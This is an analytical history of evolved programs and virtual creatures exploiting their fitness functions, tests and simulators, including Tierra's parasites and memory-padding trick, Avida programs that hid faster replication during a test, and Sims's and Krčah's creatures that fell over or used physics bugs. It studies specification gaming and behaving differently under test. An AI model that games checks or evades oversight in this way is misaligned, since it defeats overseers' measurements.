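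Suppose a mutation flips the last bit of instruction 42, turning it from NOP_0 into NOP_1. This changes the copy routine's label from 1100 to 1110, which is the end marker. The forward search stops there and returns address 44. The program adds one, requests memory for 45 instructions, and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The copy loop starts at instruction 47, so the offspring does not have it.

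The 45-instruction offspring cannot reproduce alone. When it calls the copy routine, the search finds no 1100 label in its own code and continues into the surrounding memory. If an ancestor is within range, the search finds the label there, and the offspring's processor executes the ancestor's routine. The registers still hold the offspring's own address and length, so the routine copies the offspring rather than the ancestor. Control then returns to the offspring, which divides and starts again. Judging by Ray's listing, the mutant parent must also use a neighbour's routine, because the mutation changed the only 1100 in its code.

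The parasite harms its host only by competing with it. Ray compared it to someone reading your newspaper over your shoulder. But it is a strong competitor because it is shorter than the ancestor and so takes fewer steps to copy. The copy loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies, which is about 450 for the parasite and 800 for the ancestor.

Ray reported that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which is consistent with his mutation rates. Each birth involves copying 400 bits. At his copying error rate, a bit flips once in every 12 to 31 births, and one flip in 400 hits the bit that turns his program into a parasite. This mutation should occur once in roughly 5,000 to 12,500 births, which takes between 4 and 10 million instructions, and stray mutations shorten the wait. Ray did most of the software development on a laptop that executed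 over 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so it could produce a parasite in well under an hour. Nobody planned the parasite, but it was only one bit away from the program Ray had written, and someone reading the listing with parasites in mind could have predicted it.

### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Parasites changed which hosts did well. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted them. Ray tested this by placing a 45-instruction parasite in the soup between two 79-instruction programs. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors coexisted indefinitely. Populations of 79-instruction programs sometimes stayed free of parasites for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite invaded. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one of the original instructions. Fourteen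 other 51-instruction parasites failed the same test. Ray did not explain how the resistance worked or how the parasite overcame it, so the evidence is weaker than for the first parasite, which he traced bit by bit.

Ray worked out the next step, the "hyper-parasite", in detail. One that was 80 instructions long differed from the ancestor in 19 of them, and two changes mattered. First, its copy routine jumped to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the program that had called it. Second, the hyper-parasite measured itself again after every reproduction, which reset the registers to its own location and size. A parasite that borrowed this routine lost its processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. Ray compared this to a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply to the house next door while you keep paying the bill.

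After hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, the population became genetically uniform, so a creature's neighbours were usually close relatives. "Social" programs then evolved that were 61 instructions long, about 24% shorter than the ancestor. When one of them jumped back to measure itself, it searched for a template at the end of a genome rather than the beginning. It found this template at the end of the creature just before it in memory, and execution continued past that creature's end to the program's own first instruction. This worked only if the creature before it was similar. Ray thought this cooperation evolved because it made shorter programs possible. The social programs used three-instruction templates, which allow only eight patterns, and using one another's templates as jump targets helped them to manage with so few.

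Programs of 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, then settled between the social ones and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next. The sequence from parasites to cheaters took about a billion instructions.

Ray also used the creatures for ecological experiments. He put hosts of twenty sizes in a soup without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, counting the parasite. Similarly, in nature, a predator or parasite that limits the best competitors can allow others to survive.

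### Why Ray reported cheating as biology

In Tierra, "cheating" describes what one program does to another. The 27-instruction program took processor time that the social programs would otherwise have used. Like the parasites, it did not defeat any aim of Ray's, and he had no measure of cooperation for it to falsify. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine, Ray said of the creatures' exploitation of one another that "this is just the way it works in the biological world."

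Tierra's results surprised Ray. Lehman and colleagues, who include Ray, write that he expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. They put Tierra's parasites in their chapter on convergence with biology, not among the misspecified fitness functions or the software bugs. That seems right, because Ray had made unprotected execution part of the design, even though a programmer might call it a security hole.

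Ray's training affected his interpretation at least as much as any taste for surprise did. He acknowledged this, writing that, as an ecologist, he had seen in his digital communities many of the properties he knew from natural ones, and that "what we see is what we know." He expected biologists from other specialities to recognise other things. Ray gave the parasite an ecological name, but he also printed the code that explained it, so Ronald and colleagues' complaint about researchers who record a surprise and move on does not apply to him here.

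Unplanned behaviour could also interfere with Ray's work. For the ecological experiments he needed to stop evolution, so he set the mutation rate to zero. New genotypes still appeared when parasites were present, because the parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between creatures. Ray found this remarkable as a source of variation and called it an "ad hoc sexuality", but for the experiments he added a rule that the creatures had to breed true.

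### The rule for sharing processor time

Ray claimed that his creatures determined their own fitness functions because they copied themselves. But he still decided how much processor time each one received, and this affected which ones reproduced fastest.

The length of a creature's turn is proportional to *s*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *s* is the creature's size and Ray chooses the power *p*. A creature that executes *k* instructions for every instruction it copies needs about *k* × *s* instructions to reproduce, so the number of turns it needs is proportional to *k* × *s*<sup>1−*p*</sup>.

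When *p* is 0, every program gets turns of the same length, so short programs reproduce sooner. The 45-instruction parasite can reproduce nearly 1.8 times as often as the 80-instruction ancestor, as long as it always has a host nearby. When *p* is 1, the length of a program's turn is proportional to its size, and the parasite loses this advantage. When *p* is above 1, long programs reproduce sooner.

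What evolved depended heavily on which program sizes the setting favoured. When it favoured small programs, small parasites proliferated. When it favoured large ones, programs usually grew steadily to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. In neutral runs, programs stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to sizes of about 400 to 800 within another 1 or 2 million. Ray had studied the ecology in detail only in runs that he had set to favour small programs. His best-known results therefore come from conditions that favoured leaving out the copy routine, which is an easy way for a program to become smaller.

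Even the neutral setting rewards a low *k*, that is, copying with less work. Ray wrote that equal turns select for small creatures, and that the environment's "implicit fitness function" would presumably favour replication with less processor time. Under that pressure, one run produced a 22-instruction program that replicated in 146 steps, a 5.75-fold improvement on the ancestor's 839.

Ray's claim therefore needs a qualification, because he did set a standing preference for certain sizes and for efficient copying. He specified no parasites, cheaters or target behaviour, and a parasite's success depended on the other creatures around it rather than on a formula he had fixed. Tierra differs from a system with a fitness function only in degree, in that more of the selection comes from other creatures.

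One program in Tierra defeated the purpose of a rule. Ray ran the system for fifteen billion instructions under the neutral setting (*p* = 1), in which each creature's turn equalled the size of its block of memory. He then examined one of the surviving programs. Its genome was 36 instructions long, but just before requesting memory for an offspring, it doubled the number in its size register and so requested space for 72. The slicer allotted processor time by the size of the block rather than the length of the code inside it, so the offspring got twice as much time as it would have if its block had matched its code.

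This trick created a problem because the copy loop counts down from the size in the register, which was now 72, when there were only 36 instructions to copy. Evolution had solved this too, and the program counted down twice for every instruction it copied. Its loop copied three instructions per pass in 18 steps, or six steps per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten. Because the program received a double share of processor time, Ray put the effective figure at three steps per instruction.

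The neutral setting was meant to keep a creature's size from affecting how often each of its instructions ran, and the program got round it with empty space. The administrator of a shared computer would call this an accounting fault. Ray called it an "adaptation", explained it mainly in an appendix, and reported no change to the rule. This is the example from Tierra that best fits the hypothesis that artificial life researchers enjoyed exploits they could have read as warnings, but it is only one program from one run. Ray was also not relying on the neutral setting to deliver anything, and he worked out the trick instruction by instruction, so any enjoyment evidently did not stop him from looking closely.

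### The programs that played dead in Avida

Ofria's experiment in Avida did depend on a restriction. Programs in Avida copy themselves, and those that also perform computational tasks get to execute their code faster, so they replicate faster. Ofria was studying how programs evolve when the mutation rate is high. Under those conditions, a program can do well either by replicating quickly or by having code that mutations seldom harm. He wanted to study the second, so he had to stop evolution from increasing replication speed.

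According to Lehman and colleagues, he tested each new mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. This should have stopped replication rates from improving, and at first they stayed constant, but later they began to rise.

After "a period of surprise and confusion", Ofria found the cause. The test environment always gave the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. This could happen without any program knowing about the test. Ofria's test removed every mutant that replicated faster under test conditions, so the only faster mutants left to spread were those whose speed did not show there.

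He first gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main population, so programs could no longer distinguish the test by its inputs. This helped, but rates continued to rise because some programs now used the random inputs to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. If it passed, it could perform the task in the main population and replicate faster.

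To see why such a program does well, suppose it performs the task a fraction *q* of the time and the test gives it one chance to show its speed. It passes if it doesn't perform the task during the test, which has probability 1 − *q*, and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction *q* of the time. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is 0 for a program that always performs the task, because it never passes, and for one that never performs it, because it gains nothing. It is largest when *q* is one half. Even if the real benefit is not exactly proportional to *q*, some mixture will beat both extremes. Passing once also helped a lot because Ofria's system tested programs only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a successful mutant faced no further test.

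Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, as the experiment ran, any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because he now measured replication in the experiment itself instead of in a separate test, programs could no longer escape elimination by replicating slowly in the test.

This account is fairly playful. It is titled "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test" and compares the programs to animals "playing dead" in front of a predator, with Ofria's test as the predator. But Lehman and colleagues put the case under misspecified fitness functions, and Ofria treated the behaviour as a fault as soon as he understood it. The lifelike description evidently did not stop him from repairing the experiment and pursuing his original question, rather than treating the deceptive-looking programs as a discovery.

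Lehman and colleagues published this account in 2018 and connect it with research that appeared in *Nature* in 2001. They do not say how much the replication rates rose or how many runs were affected. The account is good evidence of the sequence of problems and repairs, which Ofria was in a position to know, but weaker evidence of his mood at the time, because stories tend to become funnier over years of retelling.

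Lehman and colleagues describe another Avida case that ended differently. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction and genetic architecture, which Ofria also co-authored, noticed that the populations fell into two groups. In one, the genomes were about as long as the original 50 instructions, and in the other they were about twice as long. The cause was a quirk of the copy loop, which normally copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last. If a mutation adds a second copy instruction to the loop, the loop checks only after every second instruction.

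In a genome of 51 instructions, the loop checks after the 50th and 52nd copies, so it misses the last instruction, the 51st. It then copies the whole genome again. This time the last instruction is the 102nd copy, so the check detects it, and the offspring is exactly twice as long as its parent.

A programmer would recognise this as a loop that misses its stopping condition. Lehman and colleagues classify it as convergence with biology, because natural genomes also duplicate. They call the mechanism "unanticipated (and unintended)", but unlike the programs that played dead, it did not defeat the purpose of an experiment. In both cases the researchers looked for the cause and found it. They received the two results differently because of what they needed the programs to do, and a general fondness for surprise would not explain the difference.

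### Ray's reason for using a virtual computer

Ray worried that evolving programs might turn into viruses or worms on a real computer. He thought these could be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Antivirus software of the time typically looked for known sequences of code, so a program that rewrote itself would have been a serious problem.

He solved the problem by writing the creatures in a language that only a virtual computer could execute. He told Messenger that a virtual computer is one "that could exist but doesn't." Tierra is an ordinary program that imitates such a machine. The real computer handles a creature's code only as data and never runs it directly, so a parasite is harmless outside Tierra.

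Ray gave two further reasons for this design. A virtual computer can be moved to new hardware when the old machine becomes obsolete, and real machine code is so brittle that it might not support much evolution. He said this brittleness could make the other two reasons moot. He therefore needed a specially designed machine language whether or not the creatures were dangerous. The precaution was sensible, but he gave up almost nothing by taking it, so we can infer little from it about what he would have given up for safety.

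The precaution also dealt only with escape. Containment keeps code away from other people's machines, but it does not ensure that a rule or test measures what its author intended. The program that requested memory for 72 instructions but used only 36 got its double share without leaving the virtual computer, and Ofria's programs got past his test from inside Avida.

This would have mattered more for Ray's next plan. He wrote that he had so far worked only with "wild" programs that did nothing useful. He now proposed to insert pieces of application software into the creatures, reward them with processor time according to how well and efficiently the inserted code worked, and translate the results back into the machine code of real computers. People would then be deliberately taking evolved code out of the virtual computer, and its quality would depend on how they had scored it. Ray did not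 say how he would measure whether the code worked well.

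## Karl Sims' virtual creatures: unplanned behaviour under a fitness function

Ray had only proposed rewarding evolving programs for useful work, but by 1994 Karl Sims had built a similar system for simulated animals, which he bred for swimming, walking and other movement. He developed it at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, and described it that year in two papers, one for a computer graphics conference and one for an artificial life conference.

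The graphics paper begins with the trade-off animators face between control and realism. An animator who sets the position of every limb has full control, but the movement may look physically wrong. Applying forces to the limbs and letting a physics program do the rest produces believable movement, but makes it hard to get the figure to do anything in particular. Sims used evolution to find both the forces and the body. He acknowledged that users would lose some control, but thought the complexity they gained would often make up for it.

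Sims therefore had a practical reason to want unplanned behaviour, since it saved an animator the work of planning it. He also depended heavily on the fitness function, because it was almost the only way the user could still get a particular kind of movement.

### How a creature grows from a graph

A creature consists of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a directed graph, which is a set of nodes linked by arrows. Each node describes a block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that connects it to its parent block, and how far that joint can move. Each arrow stands for an attached block and records its position, angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. An arrow can also lead back to its own node, and a number called the recursive limit sets how many blocks this produces.

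Suppose a "body" node has one arrow back to itself and two arrows to a "leg" node, one of them mirrored, and its recursive limit is 3. The computer builds a chain of three body segments with six legs. If a mutation raises the limit to 4, the next creature has four segments and eight legs.

The nodes also contain the circuitry for the creature's "brain", so every copy of a leg has its own copy of the leg's controller. Sensors measure joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. Artificial neurons turn these signals into forces on the joints. Each neuron performs one of 23 functions, such as adding its inputs or producing a steady oscillation.

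Sims limited each muscle's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it joined. If a creature doubles in height, width and depth, its muscles become four times as strong but its body becomes eight times as heavy, so large creatures find it harder to lift their limbs. Falling over takes no strength, so the limit did not discourage tall bodies that fell.

Populations typically contained 300 creatures. The best-scoring fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the remaining places. Higher scorers had more offspring. About 40% of the offspring had a single parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two parents. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

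At that rate, a run of 100 generations tests roughly 24,000 creatures, and watching each one for ten seconds would take about 67 hours. Sims noted that scoring every creature by eye would take too much patience, so he instead inspected the most successful ones from each run.

### What Sims scored

For swimming, Sims switched off gravity, added a drag force and measured how far the creature's centre of mass travelled per unit of time. He used the creature's greatest distance from its starting point to reward straight swimming over circling. He also gave extra weight to its speed near the end of the trial, to reward continued swimming over pushing off once and coasting.

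Sims scored walking by horizontal speed over a floor with gravity and friction. He scored jumping by the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part, or by that part's average height. For following, he placed a light in several positions in turn and averaged the creature's speed toward it.

Sims used "walking" loosely, to mean any way of getting across land. Some creatures crawled or hopped on leg-like limbs, and others wagged a limb in the air so that the whole body rocked forwards. He wrote that a "surprising number" of simple creatures shuffled or hobbled along quite fast. These solutions were unexpected but valid, because the creatures did travel across land, which was all Sims had asked for.

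### Why tall creatures won by falling over

The toppling creatures came from early runs on land. According to Lehman and colleagues, the score in these runs was a creature's average speed over the ground in a trial of ten simulated seconds. Sims had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but these creatures were tall and moved by falling over. Some even somersaulted to travel further.

Whether falling over was an effective way to score for speed depended on a body's height. A uniform tower *H* metres tall that falls flat without sliding moves its centre of mass about *H*/2 metres sideways. Over an illustrative ten-second test, that is an average speed of about *H*/20 metres a second.

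If the best shuffler in the population moves at 0.3 metres a second, a tower must be taller than 6 metres to beat it, because each metre of height adds 0.05 to the tower's score. A 4-metre tower scores 0.2 and an 8-metre tower scores 0.4. Sims gave the survivors offspring in proportion to their scores, so the 8-metre tower would have about four offspring for every three of the shuffler's.

A longer trial would have lowered the score for falling. Over *T* seconds the tower's score is *H*/2*T*, so in a one-minute trial the tower would have to be 36 metres tall to match the shuffler. But longer trials take more computing time, and a tall enough tower would still win.

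Sims kept the trial short, but before scoring each body he ran it without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height. An unstable 8-metre tower has therefore already fallen when the trial starts. It has no height left to convert into distance, so it scores 0, while the shuffler still scores 0.3.

Turning off friction helps in two ways. The tower's foot slides out one way as the top falls the other, so the centre of mass drops more or less straight down. A body also can't keep its height by leaning on a leg, because the leg slips.

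The repair doesn't rule out a tower that balances, because a tall block with a flat, fairly wide base would stay upright through the settling period and could use a muscle to tip itself over once scoring began. Sims reported no such creature in his walking runs, but something close to it appeared in his second paper.

### The contest for a cube

In that paper, pairs of creatures competed for a cube that lay between them. After eight simulated seconds, the computer measured the distance from each creature to the cube, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>. The first creature's score was

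1 + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) / (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)

and the second creature's score was the same with the distances swapped. A creature that finishes 1 metre away while its opponent is 3 metres away gets 1.5, and the opponent gets 0.5. If it also pushes the opponent back to 7 metres, its score rises to 1.75. If both creatures touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more did better.

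A tall creature could win by falling onto the cube. Sims called this an "inelegant strategy", and to prevent it he started each creature under a plane that sloped upwards away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. If the plane rose at 45 degrees, an 8-metre tower would have to stand 8 metres behind the plane's lower edge. If it fell forwards, its top would reach only that edge, short of the cube. He also let each body settle before the contest, as he had for walking.

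Despite both precautions, some creatures still used a milder form of falling. Sims reported that they reached out while falling forwards and landed on top of the cube, and he listed this with crawling and rolling as one of their methods, without objecting to it. That seems consistent, since the goal was to reach the cube and keep the opponent away from it, which a creature can do with a well-aimed lunge.

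The overall winner batted the cube aside with one of its two arms, then caught it with the other. Another creature walked well but carried on blindly past the cube and over its opponent. Each score depended on the opponent, so Sims had no overall measure of progress and compared ways of pairing the creatures by how "interesting" the results were. This is the taste for surprise that the hypothesis describes, but here it worked against an exploit, falling onto the cube, which Sims discouraged partly because he found it inelegant.

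### Free energy from the simulator

Some creatures scored well because the simulated physics was wrong. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute movement. This method advances time in small steps, calculating the forces at each step and assuming that speed and acceleration stay the same until the next. That is nearly true of slow movements, but in fast ones the forces change a lot within a step, and the errors can build up.

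A weight bouncing on a spring shows how these errors add energy. If the weight bounces *f* times a second and each step lasts *h* seconds, Euler's method increases its energy by a fraction (2π*fh*)<sup>2</sup> at every step. At 150 steps a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.2% per step, which drag can absorb. At ten bounces a second, it gains about 18%, a hundred times as much. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

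The jumping runs exposed a fault in the collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's body parts touched in a certain way, the simulator threw the creature into the air. In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles mentions creatures that moved by hitting themselves with their paddles, a detail missing from both of Sims's papers.

Unlike in the falling tower case, the fault here was in the simulated physics, not the fitness function. Sims wanted fast swimmers and high jumpers, and in the simulated world these creatures did swim fast and jump high. A better formula for swimming speed would not have helped, so he had to repair the physics. Creatures then evolved many other ways of moving without breaking any physical law.

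### Krčah's jumping creatures

A repaired fitness function can have a new loophole. Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, worked on the same kind of creature with a different simulator. In *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), he started from Sims's work and proposed a new algorithm that protects novel designs from early competition.

Krčah bred virtual creatures to jump, an experiment he describes in a paper with Lehman and other colleagues. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, such a jumper would score 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall would score 15.

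Krčah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start of the trial. A motionless tower gained nothing from its height under this measure, because its lowest block stayed on the floor. But in the next experiments, he was surprised to find that some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. A pole 70 centimetres long can raise its foot to about 70 centimetres this way, ten times the height of the genuine jumps.

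The weakness of Krčah's formula was that it picked the block that was lowest at the start and scored the greatest height that block reached during the trial. Sims scored the height of the creature's lowest part, which most naturally means whichever part is lowest at each moment. A creature's score would then be the greatest height its lowest part reached, which is large only if the whole creature leaves the ground. Krčah's pole would score close to zero, because its head is on or near the floor while it turns over.

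Sims's formula looks better, but creatures still got into the air by exploiting the collision fault. A fitness function can define a jump correctly and still reward one that no real body could make.

### The same trouble on ordinary computers

In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine from MathEngine, the company they worked for. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that the fitness function was surprisingly difficult to get right, even when they only wanted creatures to move forwards.

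When Sims scored swimmers by how far their centre of mass moved, he often got creatures that pushed once, drifted and stopped. A second push would have raised the score, so the formula did favour continued swimming. But one push beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often got stuck there because no easy mutation led to anything better. Sims then gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, which helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

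Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any further travel. Taylor and Massey instead tried scoring the movement of whichever body part had moved least, so that a creature that stretches out while one end stays in place gains nothing.

Some creatures also moved so violently that numerical errors built up in the physics engine and their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the trial if there were too many. They thought evolution would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses in any physics engine.

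They concluded that, whatever the fitness function, there often seemed to be a way to score highly without doing what its designers had hoped. More careful formulas could presumably exclude each unwanted behaviour, but that would partly defeat the purpose, which was to describe the task briefly and let evolution do the rest.

Taylor and Massey called evolution "a creative machine" that a designer's preconceptions do not limit, and in the same paper they described how readily it satisfies a formula without satisfying the designer. This is good evidence that enthusiasm for surprise did not keep researchers from drawing a general lesson. However, Taylor and Massey treated the problem as a practical difficulty in making good creatures, not as a danger.

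### What Sims wrote and what he left out

Sims had given a narrower warning in 1994, in nearly the same words in both papers. He wrote that any bug that leaks energy, or even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this could be a "lazy and often amusing approach for debugging" a physics simulation, but not necessarily the most practical one.

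Sims was amused but also gave a warning. "Inevitably" makes his remark a general claim about evolution in faulty simulators, which he used to support his advice that the physics be reasonably accurate. "Often amusing" suggests that he had seen several such cases, though he apparently did not think that enjoying them was a reason to leave the bugs in.

However, the warning covers only the simulator. Sims discussed falling over elsewhere in the graphics paper, where he wrote that preventing it "can be necessary" and described the settling period. He did not add that evolution would find the gaps in a fitness function as reliably as it finds bugs in the physics, a connection Taylor and Massey made later.

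The graphics paper also leaves out most of what went wrong. It describes a simulator using the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which recalculates the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step length according to the estimated error. It mentions neither Euler's method nor the twitching swimmers, which appear in the 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues. Sims probably changed the integrator after the exploit and then described only the final version, which would make the two accounts compatible, although Lehman and colleagues don't say directly that the swimmers were the reason for the change.

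Sims had reason to be brief, since the physics was not the main subject of his paper. He explained that exploits occur and how to stop one of them, but not how many runs he lost to them, how quickly they took over a population or how long he took to notice. Lehman and colleagues do not give these figures either.

Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presents a four-minute video of the successful creatures and separately offers "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". Film-makers cut bloopers from the finished film and show them for fun, and the word "cheating" implies that these creatures had got round the task rather than discovered a new way to walk. Sims evidently enjoyed them but kept them apart from his results. The reel isn't separately dated, so we can't tell from it how he felt while the early runs were failing.

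Sims more plausibly missed a warning at the ends of the two papers, where he suggested that evolution might be a practical route to intelligent behaviour. He expected that a control system capable of it might be "a complex mess beyond our understanding", and he saw an advantage in not having to understand what evolution produces. Understanding hardly matters when a user can see that a creature is just a falling tower, but if a behaviour were too complicated to judge by watching, the user would have little except the score to judge it by. Sims had already written that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit faults in their simulated world, but he did not apply this to the intelligent systems he hoped to evolve.

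## Robotics, circuits and software: exploits reported as faults

Sims's creatures only had to move on a screen, so he could deal with bugs by fixing his simulator. Other researchers, many of them in or near the artificial life field, needed evolved designs to work on a physical robot, in an electronic circuit or in a program that somebody would use. They ran into the same kinds of exploit as Sims and Ofria, and mostly reported them as faults.

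### Brooks's warning about simulated robots

Roboticists worried about the reality gap before they had evolved many robots. At the first European conference on artificial life, in Paris in December 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks discussed using the field's methods to program real machines. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well in simulation would fail completely on real robots. A simulated sensor can report the exact distance to a wall, but a real one, he wrote, gives at best a fuzzy approximation of what it seems to measure and often returns something completely different.

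A faulty simulator causes trouble for any controller, including a hand-written one. Evolution makes the trouble worse because it finds and exploits the simulator's errors, as Sims warned in 1994. Brooks had already given a more general warning at an artificial life conference.

Two Sussex researchers, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, proposed some precautions in 1992. They wanted simulators to be based on large amounts of measured data and to include random noise in the simulated sensors and motors. They suggested adding more noise than the real robot has, because they thought a controller that could cope with the extra uncertainty might also cope with the simulator's errors.

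Noise changes which controllers win. Without it, the same situation in a simulator always produces the same readings and the same movement, so a controller can depend on very fine details. Suppose one controller earns 10 points when everything goes exactly right and 2 points otherwise, while a cruder one earns 7 points whatever happens. In a noise-free simulator where everything always goes right, the first controller scores 10 and takes over the population. If noise makes things go exactly right in only one trial in four, the first controller's average falls to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, and the cruder one wins with 7.

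Noise large enough to swamp a detail of the simulator removes the benefit of exploiting that detail. It doesn't make the simulator more accurate, and the error that the first controller exploited may still be there.

### Testing noise on a real robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested these ideas on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors responded and built a simulator from the results. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks: avoiding obstacles in a small arena and driving towards a desk lamp.

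For obstacle avoidance, the score was

*F* = *V* (1 − √*D*)

where *V* is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial. To get *D*, the computer subtracts one wheel's speed from the other's at each step, adds up the differences and ignores the sign of the total. A robot that turns left as often as right has a *D* near zero, while one that always turns left has a larger *D* and loses points. An earlier team had also penalised closeness to objects. Jakobi and his co-workers dropped that term because the arena was cluttered, so a robot could not go fast and straight without avoiding things.

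The experimenters used three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They did five runs for each noise level and task, 30 in all. Each run began with 64 random networks and lasted for 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation consisted of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera. They scored each network out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

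| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality of behaviour | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise scored best on both measures in both tasks. However, each score is an average over only five networks, and the experimenters marked them subjectively. The marks also varied a lot within each group. For example, the match scores of the five noise-free obstacle avoiders ranged from 4 to 8.

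One of the noise-free networks evolved a strategy that noise would have prevented. It always turned the robot exactly ninety degrees, which kept it going round the simulated arena indefinitely and earned a good score. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not repeat the same lap. The network also ignored objects on one side, which did not matter on the perfect route but led to collisions on the real robot.

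Another network exploited the noise in its simulation. It steered towards the lamp with two light sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit, and their signals were too weak to drive the wheels steadily. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both signals up at once and drove the robot forwards. On the real Khepera, which had less noise, the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. Jakobi and colleagues gave the network 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

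Adding extra noise for safety has limits, since a simulator with too much noise is also inaccurate. The experimenters concluded that the noise level had to be right, and described their support for adding extra noise as inconclusive.

Noise also does not correct a formula that rewards the wrong thing. The researchers had expected *D* to force the robot to turn both ways, but only two of the fifteen obstacle avoiders did so. Those two got the highest marks for quality. Most of the others turned in only one direction or followed walls.

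Brooks had predicted complete failure, but every network's behaviour on the robot bore some resemblance to its behaviour in simulation. Jakobi and colleagues acknowledged that the Khepera has very accurate motors and is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. They thought more complicated robots would still have to evolve in the real world, at least for the time being. A compromise is to evolve controllers in simulation and then on the robot. One earlier team's simulated controllers had transferred badly to the Khepera, but a few more generations on the robot itself made them reliable. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* also favours a hybrid approach, but warns that it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

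### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, who worked in the same school at Sussex, avoided simulator errors by testing every candidate circuit on a real chip. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his experiment with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. He used a 10 by 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits specified how the cells were connected and what each one did.

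The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than its cells' response times, and many people thought it couldn't be done.

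Thompson played each candidate five bursts of each tone in random order and added up its output voltage during each burst. The score was

*F* = (1/10) × | *k*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>10</sub> |

where *S*<sub>1</sub> is the total for the five 1 kHz bursts, *S*<sub>10</sub> is the total for the five 10 kHz bursts, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are constants. The constants were there because of an exploit. A circuit that simply connects the input to the output is useless, but Thompson's measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so such a circuit still earned a small score. His constants imply that the difference was only about 0.7%, yet with equal constants the population got stuck on these circuits and never improved. Thompson chose *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> so that they scored zero. He mentions the matter in two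 sentences, as a calibration step.

Each generation contained 50 circuits. The best one in the first generation held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best was copying the input to the output. Thompson wrote that some of the waveforms after that would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

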